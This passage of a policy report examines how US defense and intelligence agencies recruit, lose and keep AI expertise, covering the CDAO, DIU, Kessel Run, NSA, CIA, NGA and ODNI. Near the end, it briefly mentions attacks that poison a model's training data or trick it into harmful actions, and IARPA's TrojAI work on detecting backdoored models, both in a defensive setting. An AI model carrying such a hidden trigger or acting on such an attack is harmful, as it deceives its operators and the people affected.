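One good reason for the citizenship rule is that a foreign government could pressure a researcher's relatives. But the rule leaves agencies competing for a smaller group of people than companies can hire from, and the citizens in that group know the pool is small. Agencies can still learn from noncitizens through their published research or unclassified university projects.

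### Contractors and the people who manage them

A manager who can't hire a specialist can often pay a contractor to provide one. Contractors are not bound by the federal pay scale, which is why Raff recommended using them. He had an interest in the advice because he worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, but many agencies do get technical work done this way.

Relying on contractors gradually changes what an agency's own staff are good at. They write the requirements, choose a supplier, check that the deliverables have arrived and approve the invoices. Their managers judge them on whether the project met its budget and schedule. Engineers who would rather build or test systems go to work for the contractor, where those jobs are. After some years, the agency may have hardly any staff who can tell whether a contractor's model works.

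Brookings' data fit this account, but they come from public inventories, so they reveal little about classified systems. Among AI projects for which agencies disclosed the developer, contractors were involved in 72% of those in full use. Projects not yet in use were split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Agencies may be building up their own skills, which would show first in newer projects. Alternatively, their staff may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to turn them into systems that thousands of people can use.

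In a review of the Pentagon's financial management staff, GAO recommended a strategy for identifying the functions that contractors performed. The Pentagon disagreed, saying that contractors determine the specific skills needed. If officials took the same view of AI, they would have no way to decide which of those skills to hire for.

Cameron Stanley, who leads the CDAO, complained at an intelligence conference in 2026 that "you can't convince these kids" to want a blue badge when people with green badges do "the exact same work," according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. In the intelligence agencies, blue badges usually mark government employees and green badges mark contractors. Stanley said that young people found everything else about the alternative more appealing, and that "the mission only goes so far."

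The young people Stanley described already have the citizenship and clearances that the job requires, and they already do the work. If they still refuse to become government employees, the likely reasons are pay, promotion prospects and the other terms of federal employment. His remark is only one official's impression, and he made it while arguing for new incentives. But it suggests that faster clearances would do little to move people from contractors to agencies, though they might help with applicants from outside.

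### Staff the Pentagon could not count

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The Pentagon had described kinds of AI work and listed some occupations that involve it, such as computer scientist. But it had not entered the new AI roles in its personnel databases, put anyone in charge of finishing the task, or set a deadline. It therefore could not properly assess its AI staff or forecast how many more it would need.

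The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations but objected that GAO had confused occupations with work roles, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*. Occupations and work roles do differ, since two computer scientists may have the same occupation while only one of them works on AI. GAO denied the confusion and replied that the Pentagon had never explained where it occurred, and the Pentagon still lacked the list in either case.

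In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label the AI roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it would need more money. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025. GAO considers its third recommendation, to make the Pentagon's workforce plans consistent, partly addressed. It lists the other two, to assign responsibility and set a timeline, as open.

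Without such a list, officials also choose badly among the people they already have. ARI cites a 2021 study that found the military often filled AI posts when it happened to have both the money and a vacancy, whether or not the person's skills matched the job. Those looking for AI talent relied on word of mouth, and many service members with useful skills ended up in jobs unrelated to AI.

GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon's civilian staff then shrank by 78,375, or 9.9%, in the year to January 2026, to 714,780. Officials approved about 53,200 applications to resign with several months of paid leave, and a hiring freeze helped keep recruitment about 59,500 below the level of recent years.

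GAO's total does not separate AI specialists from mechanics and accountants, and the Pentagon would have had trouble doing so itself. The Pentagon may therefore have lost few people with rare AI skills in the cuts. But there is some reason for concern, because staff volunteered to leave, and people who can easily find another job are the most likely to volunteer.

The Navy's instructions also required offices to eliminate one post for every employee who applied to the first resignation program, even if the office refused the application. An office that refused to let its only machine-learning engineer go would still have to give up another post.

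Officials at eight of the 12 Pentagon organizations GAO examined reported benefits from the cuts, such as a better organized workforce, and officials at nine reported problems. The Pentagon had no plan to study what it could learn from the cuts, but it agreed with GAO's recommendation to make one.

### Whether mission and good tools make up for pay

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thought in 2021 that interesting work and modern tools mattered more than money. Raff made a similar case in more detail. He wanted agencies to find an AI "champion" and give that person enough computing power, freedom to choose a technical approach and the right to refuse a bad project. He also wanted agencies to approve conference trips within three months. Raff warned that carelessly promoting or moving the champion could create an "AI vacuum," because their staff might follow them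 or leave for better-paid jobs. This is plausible, but he offered no data on whether it works.

The Tech Force provides some better evidence, since its first 500 or so recruits show that federal service attracts some technical people. But most are early in their careers and have signed up for only two years, so their decision is weak evidence of whether a researcher would turn down $1 million a year to work for the government, or whether anyone would stay for ten years.

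Private-sector recruiters doubt that mission is enough to attract people to government. In interviews summarized by ARI, they told the research organization RAND emphatically that federal pay was too low. One said their company paid software engineers more than any senior federal executive could legally earn. However, recruiters see the people who choose industry and seldom meet those who never applied to private companies because they preferred public service.

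Agencies can fix their tools more easily than their salaries. Stanley said that GenAI.mil recreates what users would have outside the department and would soon add more companies' models. That removes one everyday annoyance, but specialists whose agency can't give them the means to do research on models would still be accepting lower pay for less interesting work.

Mission and tools probably matter most where the difference in pay is modest, as it is for academics, young engineers and some contractors. They can make a $180,000 job competitive with a $250,000 one, but few people will give up $800,000 a year for them. An agency that wants staff who stay would do better to recruit people facing the smaller pay gap, and to borrow the frontier researchers it can't afford to hire.

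The Pentagon could test this by asking people why they leave. ARI found no comprehensive data on which AI specialists had left the department or what might have kept them. Without that information, officials could spend years trying to raise the pay ceiling, or buy better computers, without fixing the problem that made people leave.

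## Whether special technology offices keep the expertise they gather

Pentagon leaders have often tried to avoid slow hiring and buying by setting up special technology offices with their own rules. An engineer who would not apply for an ordinary federal job may join a small team that answers to a top official and works on an urgent problem. But a new secretary can move the office, replace its chief or freeze its hiring, which gives the engineer less reason to stay. The people who could judge a new model may leave even if the office keeps its name, budget and software.

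### From Project Maven to the CDAO

In 2017, intelligence analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. That year the Pentagon started Project Maven, a team under its undersecretary for intelligence, to use AI to pick out objects in the video and direct analysts to them. The models could do this, but analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and paste what they found into slides, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) submitted to a House subcommittee. So the team sent engineers to sit with the analysts, study how they made decisions, and build the software around that.

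Many of the engineers worked for companies. Google supplied some of Maven's AI until 2018, when it decided not to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) followed in 2018 with a much wider task: turning AI experiments into working tools for the whole military. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says that the Pentagon put the center under its chief information officer and told it to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. The center also had large projects of its own in equipment maintenance, disaster relief, troops' health and office work. But coordinating a project gave it much less control than paying for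 one, and a military service that funded its own AI had little reason to take the center's advice.

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to replace the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) says the aim was to get "perpetually stalled prototypes" into use. The CDAO also absorbed Project Maven, the chief data officer's staff, the Advana data platform, and the Defense Digital Service, which had brought engineers from technology companies into the Pentagon for short tours since 2015.

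The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, who can settle disputes between the services. It was in charge of AI policy and shared data systems and could send engineers to help in a crisis. The merger was not quite complete, because a law required the chief data officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer.

The CDAO could recruit and had money. Soon after it opened in June 2022, the Pentagon hired nearly a dozen senior leaders for it, including a chief technology officer from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. His directorate alone had more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

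Plumb and Horowitz point to one clear success from this period, a program to connect the military's command centers. Officers worked directly with engineers on it. The program had a basic working version after 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Radha Plumb led the CDAO from April 2024 to January 2025, so she is partly judging her own work.

### The departures of 2025

By May 2025 much of the CDAO's leadership had left or was leaving. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists among them the heads of mission analytics, command-and-control work and a major series of experiments, the acting deputy for acquisitions, and the director of the Defense Digital Service together with her team. One official said the office was "clearly in crisis." Some took the administration's resignation offers and others chose to leave on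 their own. Staff also knew officials were considering merging the office with another technology office, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, was phoning staff to ask about their leaders.

The office could not easily replace them. On February 28 Secretary Hegseth had ordered that no vacant civilian post "may be filled" without his approval, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. A hiring freeze depletes an office far more when its staff serve short tours. If departures are evenly spread and nobody quits early, an office with two-year tours loses half its staff in a one-year freeze, compared with a twentieth in an office where people stay for twenty years.

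The CDAO also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate. An official told DefenseScoop that this would have "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had technical staff. Spreading engineers across directorates is reasonable, and similar to what had worked for Maven. But the official would not say where the directorate's people and money had gone, so it is impossible to tell how much expertise the office kept.

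Some of those who left still work on defense. The former chief technology officer went back to Lincoln Laboratory, which does much of its research for the Pentagon. Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisitions, had helped found Tradewinds, an online marketplace where the Pentagon finds AI and data products. By October 2026 she was in charge of buying drones for a new Pentagon team (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). The department still benefits from her experience, but the AI office no longer does.

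An office can keep some of what its buyers know by writing it down, but GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases. A buyer who learned from a mistake which data rights or tests to put in a contract could therefore leave without recording the lesson, and a successor might repeat the mistake.

### The move under the research chief

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg transferred supervision of the CDAO from himself to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wrote in a memo that this would speed up delivery, bring research closer to use in the field and clarify who would pay for shared AI systems over the long term. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion."

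Critics thought that moving the office from the deputy secretary to the research department would sideline it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was JAIC's first director, said that when an office is taken away from the deputy secretary, the force concludes that "this isn't a priority," whatever the intention. Plumb and Horowitz argued that putting AI in the research department would suggest it was still experimental. The office's projects would also have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had slowed AI down before.

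The critics had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military. It too once reported to the research chief, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence." Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

Officials said the move had the opposite effect. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the CDAO could concentrate on delivering tools because it no longer had to run its own business office. He thought the move had made AI "more prominent."

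Most of the exodus came before the move, so the move did not cause it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, Michael said that the office had great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left." That may be true of some of them, though he joined the Pentagon only in May 2025. The resignation offers and the threat of a merger are simpler explanations for so many departures at once. Michael also admitted that rebuilding was "really hard right now" because industry pays so much.

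The record since August 2025 mostly supports the officials on speed, and the critics' prediction that adoption would slow looks wrong so far. In December the office launched GenAI.mil, which had 1.2 million users by May 2026. Stanley told Congress the CDAO could now award a flexible contract in as little as 45 days, a process that had once taken years. He said the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users and, with the office's data platform, had helped American forces strike over 13,000 targets in the war with Iran.

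But the office can deliver tools quickly without knowing much about them. GenAI.mil gives staff access to models that companies have built, starting with Google's. By May the CDAO had trained about 30,000 people to use it, or one user in 40. Stanley's statement gives the number of targets struck but not the number of mistakes. It also says that Maven and the data platform cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere, that they cut the time needed to synchronize targeting "from weeks to hours," but it doesn't explain how the two measures are related.

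The effects of the new reporting line are also hard to separate from those of Hegseth's personal interest in AI. An office with the secretary's attention may do well wherever it sits on the organization chart. A clearer test will come under a secretary with other priorities, because the office will then have a research chief between it and the deputy secretary.

### New leaders and a new name in 2026

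Douglas Matty took over the CDAO in April 2025 and left after eight months to work on missile defense, about a week after GenAI.mil launched. Mapes filled in until January 2026, when Hegseth appointed Stanley, the office's fourth permanent chief since 2022. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had worked at the Pentagon before that, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*. His career shows that an expert who leaves can return with newer knowledge.

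Hegseth announced the appointment as part of a wider overhaul that put six technology organizations under Michael's direction. He gave the CDAO seven projects, including GenAI.mil, drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that many of Stanley's new team had left or passed up "lucrative careers" at companies such as Palantir, Databricks and Meta. Breaking Defense noted that the overhaul also dissolved three overlapping oversight bodies but left some "bureaucratic question marks."

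On November 13 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in their titles and documents. Programs and contracts would continue "uninterrupted," according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not mean the office has more advanced AI.

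Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven program, less than four months after news of her appointment, and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon would not say who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, said that who runs such a program is not a minor detail.

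If the source is right, the recruits from industry have not yet given the office stable leadership. Secrecy about officials' names is also a problem, because a commander who finds a fault in Maven needs to know whom to call, and Congress can't question an official whose name it doesn't know.

### The responsible-AI office

The clearest evidence of lost expertise concerns the people who are supposed to check AI rather than those who deliver it. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust in AI through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring," its officials told GAO for *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (October 2026). It was also supposed to help the military adopt AI faster by removing policy obstacles.

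The division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A 2023 memo had authorized the posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO restructured after its move under the research chief, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the GAO report, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

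The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by that February, or 126 for each person in the division. The comparison is rough because the services and defense agencies carry out most of the checks themselves, and the division mainly gives them guidance and tools. But giving guidance still requires keeping up with the technology, and three people cannot know much about target recognition, language models and AI agents all at once.

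The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the Pentagon, also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because CDAO officials were busy with other work, including a set of tools for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

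The Trump administration's reorganization can't explain all of this. The council stopped meeting under President Biden, when the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary, and started again in the same month as the move. Even a well-placed office seems to neglect this work when it has something to launch. Since then, officials have stopped expecting to fill the posts. The January 2026 strategy requires models without limits on lawful military uses, which also makes an ethicist's job harder to justify to whoever controls the budget.

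GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both.

Officials are probably right that the CDAO now delivers faster. GAO's findings don't contradict that, because an office that assigns its scarce experts to launching products has fewer left to check whether the products work.

### Chief AI officers without a budget or staff

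Many parts of the national security system also have a chief AI officer. At Cyber Command, Ronzelle Green took over the job from Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny in September 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *Ronzelle Green Named US Cyber Command Chief AI Officer*). The Pentagon created the post to help the command adopt AI. Creating a post like this is easier than creating an office, because an agency can give the title to someone who already has another full-time job.

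An officer with no budget or staff can still be somewhat useful. Colleagues know whom to ask, outside experts know whom to warn, and someone has a reason to keep a list of the AI systems the agency uses. The officer can also tell the agency's head that a plan makes no sense. But the officer can't pay for a test, hire an engineer to repair a faulty system, or spend a month examining one model when fifty others also need review.

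GAO's report describes a parallel case at the Pentagon. One of the first tasks finished in the department's responsible-AI plan was to have each component hire or designate someone to lead the work, but almost half of the plan's tasks were still unfinished four years later.

A veto can partly make up for a chief AI officer's lack of money. If a commander needs the officer's signature before using a new system, the program's managers have to produce evidence that it works. But an officer without staff must often rely on those managers, who want the signature, or on the company that made the system to judge that evidence. The post is therefore much more valuable in an agency that can borrow evaluators from elsewhere, such as the Commerce Department's testing center.

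### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to help the military buy from companies that normally avoid defense work. It relies on "other transactions," agreements that Congress has exempted from most federal purchasing rules.

DIU typically starts with a military unit's problem and publishes a short description of it instead of detailed specifications. Companies reply with a few pages or slides. DIU invites the most promising companies to present their products, then negotiates price, milestones and rights to the technology with one or more of them. It aims to sign an agreement within two or three months for building or adapting a prototype. If the prototype succeeds, the military can give the same company a production contract without another competition.

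This process depends more on the buyer's expertise than ordinary purchasing does. Under the standard rules, a contracting officer can compare each bid with a list of requirements. DIU's staff have no such list and must judge from a presentation and a trial whether an unfamiliar product will do what its maker promises.

The unit has drawn its staff from civilians on limited terms, military officers between other assignments, and reservists with jobs in technology. Its recent leaders know more about finance and war than about AI. Owen West, a Marine veteran who became director in March 2026, had traded natural gas and electricity at Goldman Sachs, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU Introduces Five Additions to Senior Leadership Team*. His deputy, Travis Metz, once founded an AI consulting firm but spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity. People with that background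 can judge whether a start-up is likely to survive, which matters to a buyer, but would need help judging the quality of its AI model.

DIU has also struggled to get its prototypes into wide use, because the services control most of the money for production. In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board said the unit needed a larger budget and more infrastructure to help new suppliers grow (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*).

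Instead, DIU had four leaders in about 14 months. Its director, Doug Beck, resigned in August 2025 for reasons that were "not immediately clear" (Albon 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). Michael then ran DIU alongside his main job until West arrived. In October 2026, West took leave to run a new drone organization and Metz became acting director (Vincent 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*).

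West had already cut the unit's priorities from seven, one of which was AI, to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs," the networks that connect sensors to weapons (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). All three use AI, so engineers who work on computer vision or navigation still have plenty to do, but experts in language models or cyber defense have less reason to stay.

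DIU has better legal protection than the CDAO. Its director has a direct line to the secretary, and in January 2026 the government made it a "field activity," a status intended to give it "durable authorities" (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026). It is still developing new ways to buy, including a contract model that would speed up clearances for start-ups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). But DIU's legal protections did not prevent a new director from dropping AI as a separate priority within four months of arriving. A law cannot easily keep a particular group of experts in an office, even if it keeps the office open.

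### Kessel Run's tanker planner

One of DIU's early projects led to the Air Force's best-known software factory, a military unit that writes and updates its own software instead of ordering a finished product from a contractor. The project began at the center at Al Udeid in Qatar that directed American air operations in the Middle East. Every day, five or six people there spent eight hours or more using magnets on a large whiteboard to plan where tanker aircraft would refuel other planes.

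Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air forces in the region, asked DIU for help. "We're fighting a war, so I can't fix all the issues," he told Breaking Defense, and he gave DIU the most urgent ones. Less than four months later, the planners had a working tool called Jigsaw, according to Acquisition Talk's *The story of US Air Force’s Kessel Run* (2021). Jigsaw replaced the whiteboard with a touch screen and helped catch scheduling errors. The planners began using it in the spring of 2017, and the Air Force set up Kessel Run to do the same for other software.

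Accounts agree that Jigsaw saved a lot of work but differ on how much. AFCENT, the Air Force command that used it, quoted a project member who said that daily planning had gone from five people working 8 to 12 hours each to three people working 4 or 5 hours each, or from 40 to 60 hours of labor to 12 to 15. Acquisition Talk describes one person doing the job in three hours.

Better plans also let the Air Force fly one fewer tanker and save 400,000 to 500,000 pounds of fuel a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine valued the weekly savings at $750,000 to $1 million, or about $13 a gallon. That is several times the usual price of jet fuel, so the figure probably includes the cost of flying the tankers. AFCENT gave a higher estimate of about $200,000 a day.

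Kessel Run made a much larger claim when it announced that two NATO units had received Jigsaw, saying the tool had saved more than $500 million in fuel. Saving that much would take almost seven years at $200,000 a day, and between nine and thirteen years at the magazine's weekly rate. The rate may well have risen, since Federal News Network later reported savings of 200,000 gallons a week, roughly three times the early figure. Even if the real total is half what Kessel Run claims, Jigsaw was an excellent investment.

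Kessel Run had advantages that most military offices lack. *Kessel Run*, an MIT case study, describes it as a hybrid unit with a culture that supported quick experiments, unusual funding and contracts, and different ways of training people. Airmen who worked on its software became better programmers, and AFCENT expected them to take their skills back to their home units. A software factory like this can therefore spread expertise when people leave, provided that their next unit gives them programming work.

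In March 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force software factories* reported that Kessel Run was changing how it operated and that some people were objecting. Software factories are especially vulnerable to such changes because software needs repairs and updates for as long as anyone uses it. The Air Force has to keep people who understand Jigsaw's code, or pay a company to learn it, long after enthusiasm for a new unit has faded.

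### What the survivors have in common

Maven and Jigsaw lasted because particular people needed them every day. The engineers on both projects started with a tedious job and worked closely with the people who did it. If a new leader had canceled Jigsaw, the planners at Al Udeid would have had to go back to their whiteboard, and their general would have complained. JAIC was supposed to help the whole military, and the Defense Digital Service moved from one urgent problem to the next, so neither had users who needed it as much.

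The Responsible AI Division was in an even weaker position, because a commander notices when a targeting system stops working but may not notice for months that nobody has tested it properly. The four Pentagon components that felt the lack of the council's help had little power to make the council meet.

A product can survive even if the government keeps little expertise in-house. Maven has changed offices, suppliers and program directors, and thousands of officers still use it, partly because Palantir's engineers keep it running. That continuity is valuable in a war, but relying on Palantir leaves much of the detailed knowledge of the system with a company that profits from it. Jigsaw is more encouraging because a government unit developed it and kept improving it.

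The offices that survived also needed steady money from the ordinary budget. Pentagon leaders are now making the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a place in the long-term budget and makes it much harder to cancel. Stanley told Congress that programs of record had too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival," and that Maven succeeded by departing from that model. The Pentagon now has to give Maven stable funding without bringing back the slow practices it was designed to avoid.

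Evaluators could have the same kind of protection. If commanders needed an independent test result before deploying a new model, they would have a reason to complain when seven of ten testing jobs were vacant.

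## Whether intelligence agencies are better placed to build expertise

The Pentagon set up its first department-wide AI office only in 2018, and it has struggled to keep the people it brought together. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, have employed mathematicians, engineers and image specialists for generations. They also hire outside the ordinary civil service and offer work that would be a crime anywhere else, such as breaking into a foreign government's computers. These advantages help most in fields the agencies already knew, and much less with frontier AI models or with judging what a foreign laboratory can do.

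### The NSA's mathematicians

Making and breaking codes is largely mathematics, and the NSA describes itself in a recruitment notice as the country's largest employer of mathematicians and mathematical statisticians. New hires in these fields spend three years in a training program, mostly on six-month tours in offices they choose, and take courses from the agency's experts. A separate research group develops new mathematical techniques for spying and cyber defense.

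The NSA rotates its technical staff within one organization, as did the Japanese firms that Cohen and Levinthal admired. Its staff's mathematical training is also useful, because machine learning relies heavily on statistics and algebra. A mathematician can probably learn to design a fair test of a model much faster than a program manager can.

But machine learning is only one of a dozen fields the notice lists, and applicants don't need to know how to program. They also can't learn frontier companies' secret training methods from published research. The agency still needed Anthropic's engineers to help it use Mythos.

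The NSA's separate pay system doesn't always pay more than the General Schedule, despite its reputation for generosity. The notice offers between $87,362 and $172,578, depending on experience and location, and the top figure is about $25,000 below the General Schedule's maximum for 2026. As elsewhere in government, a postdoc would gain from the move and a frontier researcher would lose most of their income. One notice can't show what the NSA pays its scarcest specialists.

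The job is also less secure than it once was. Most new mathematicians serve a two-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest." Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025) reported that the agency had lost about 2,000 employees that year. That would be about 5% of its workforce, which a Maryland fact sheet had put at 39,000.

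The NSA also stopped recruiting for its honors program for lawyers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025). That matters for AI because the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI models complies with surveillance law.

### The AI Security Center

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, as Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) later included a section establishing the center. The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, in keeping with the administration's new term for AI.

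NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the center's job of protecting AI systems as keeping them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." An attacker might slip false examples into a model's training data, trick a finished model into a harmful action, or get it to reveal secrets. In October 2026, the center joined the Commerce Department's testing center and other bodies in advising organizations on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

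This is the kind of AI knowledge that suits the NSA best. Its staff have long looked for weaknesses in other people's systems and defended American ones, and a model is another system to attack or defend. That experience helps explain why the White House assigned the agency's director to identify models with dangerous hacking abilities.

The NSA knows less about how to use such models itself. Kosiba says the agency has used various forms of AI for decades, but much of that experience predates general-purpose models. In June 2026, The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts* described the agency as "grappling to understand" how best to bring AI into its operations.

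The NSA buys access to commercial models, and Kosiba wants access to "all" of them. Defense One notes that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it inside a government system, or getting access for security tests. Staff who only type questions into a company's service will learn far less than staff who can examine a copy of the model. Agencies can also lose access, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

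### The CIA's AI "coworkers"

The CIA's technical staff have mostly worked in two directorates. The Directorate of Science and Technology develops devices and methods for collecting intelligence, and the Directorate of Digital Innovation, created in 2015, brought together much of the agency's work on data, computing and cyber operations. Both exist largely to equip the officers who recruit spies and the analysts who write reports.

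CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose and check drafts against the agency's standards for sound analysis (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

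Ellis promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts." That will be hard to guarantee if it drafts key judgments, a report's main conclusions and often the only part a busy official reads. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may correct its details without asking whether the conclusion is right.

The figure of 300 projects doesn't measure how much the CIA's own staff know. Some projects may be trials with a dozen users, and contractors may have built many of the 300. Ellis wants to buy from several vendors because the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. This suggests the CIA is mainly learning to adapt other people's models to secret work, which is valuable but different from knowing how to make them.

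### Image specialists at the NGA

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets images from satellites and aircraft. In a statement to Congress, the NGA (2026) said it had more than 15,000 specialists at over 200 sites in 20 countries, including some inside every combatant command.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the geospatial part of Project Maven in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that the software, which picks out objects for analysts to examine, had 20,000 active users by May 2025.

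Of the four agencies, the NGA probably has the existing skills that best match its new tools. If a model labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, an experienced image analyst can often see the mistake without knowing how the model works. A language model's forecast of Chinese policy is harder for anyone to check. Image analysts can also label training examples for the next version of their model.

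The NGA has also begun to test models formally. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, it wrote evaluation criteria and a standard "model card," a document that describes a model and its limits. By 2025 it had accredited only two models, one from another intelligence agency and one from its own Maven program, where it was judging its own work. Still, a buyer with written criteria and staff who can recognize a wrong answer is better placed than most.

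When the NGA named Mark Munsell its chief AI officer in 2024, he kept his job as head of its Data and Digital Innovation directorate. He therefore had technical staff to call on, unlike a chief AI officer who has only the title. But a person who holds both jobs may have to question AI projects that they also run.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys commercial satellite images as well as using the government's own. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), Lt. Gen. Bredenkamp says he expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal 2032. Unless the workforce grows just as fast, software will have to examine many images that no person ever sees. Image analysts will then catch fewer of the software's mistakes by eye, and the NGA will depend more on formal tests.

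### The director's shrinking office

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 members of the intelligence community. It needs people who can set common rules for AI, compare what the agencies are doing and stop them from buying the same thing twice. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the director more duties on testing standards, training and foreign AI.

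The office has had fewer and fewer people to do this. It had about 2,000 employees in February 2025 and 1,500 by that August, according to CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the office was little more than half its original size. Later that month the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced another round of terminations without disclosing how many people would lose their jobs, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

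Supporters of the cuts argue that the office had grown far beyond its purpose. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650 full-time employees. Many of those who left in the summer of 2026 were on loan and went back to the CIA or another agency, so the government kept their skills. But the director lost people who could see what different agencies were doing, and a small coordinating office needs such people more than a large one does.

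The cuts went far enough that the next director, Jay Clayton, began to reverse some of them. He took office in August 2026 and by November was asking some of those let go to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

### IARPA and In-Q-Tel

Two smaller bodies give the agencies access to outside research and products. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which is part of the director's office, pays universities and companies to work on hard technical problems. Its TrojAI program, for example, funded work on detecting AI models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. IARPA's program managers have to know a field well enough to pose a useful problem and recognize a good solution. They usually serve for only a few years, so their knowledge is fairly current, but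 IARPA loses it when they leave.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that the CIA set up in 1999, buys stakes in start-ups whose products could help intelligence agencies. It was an early investor in Palantir. Its staff see many young companies' technology and can warn an agency when a product is mostly marketing. But they are not government employees, and they have less influence over frontier developers, which raise billions of dollars elsewhere.

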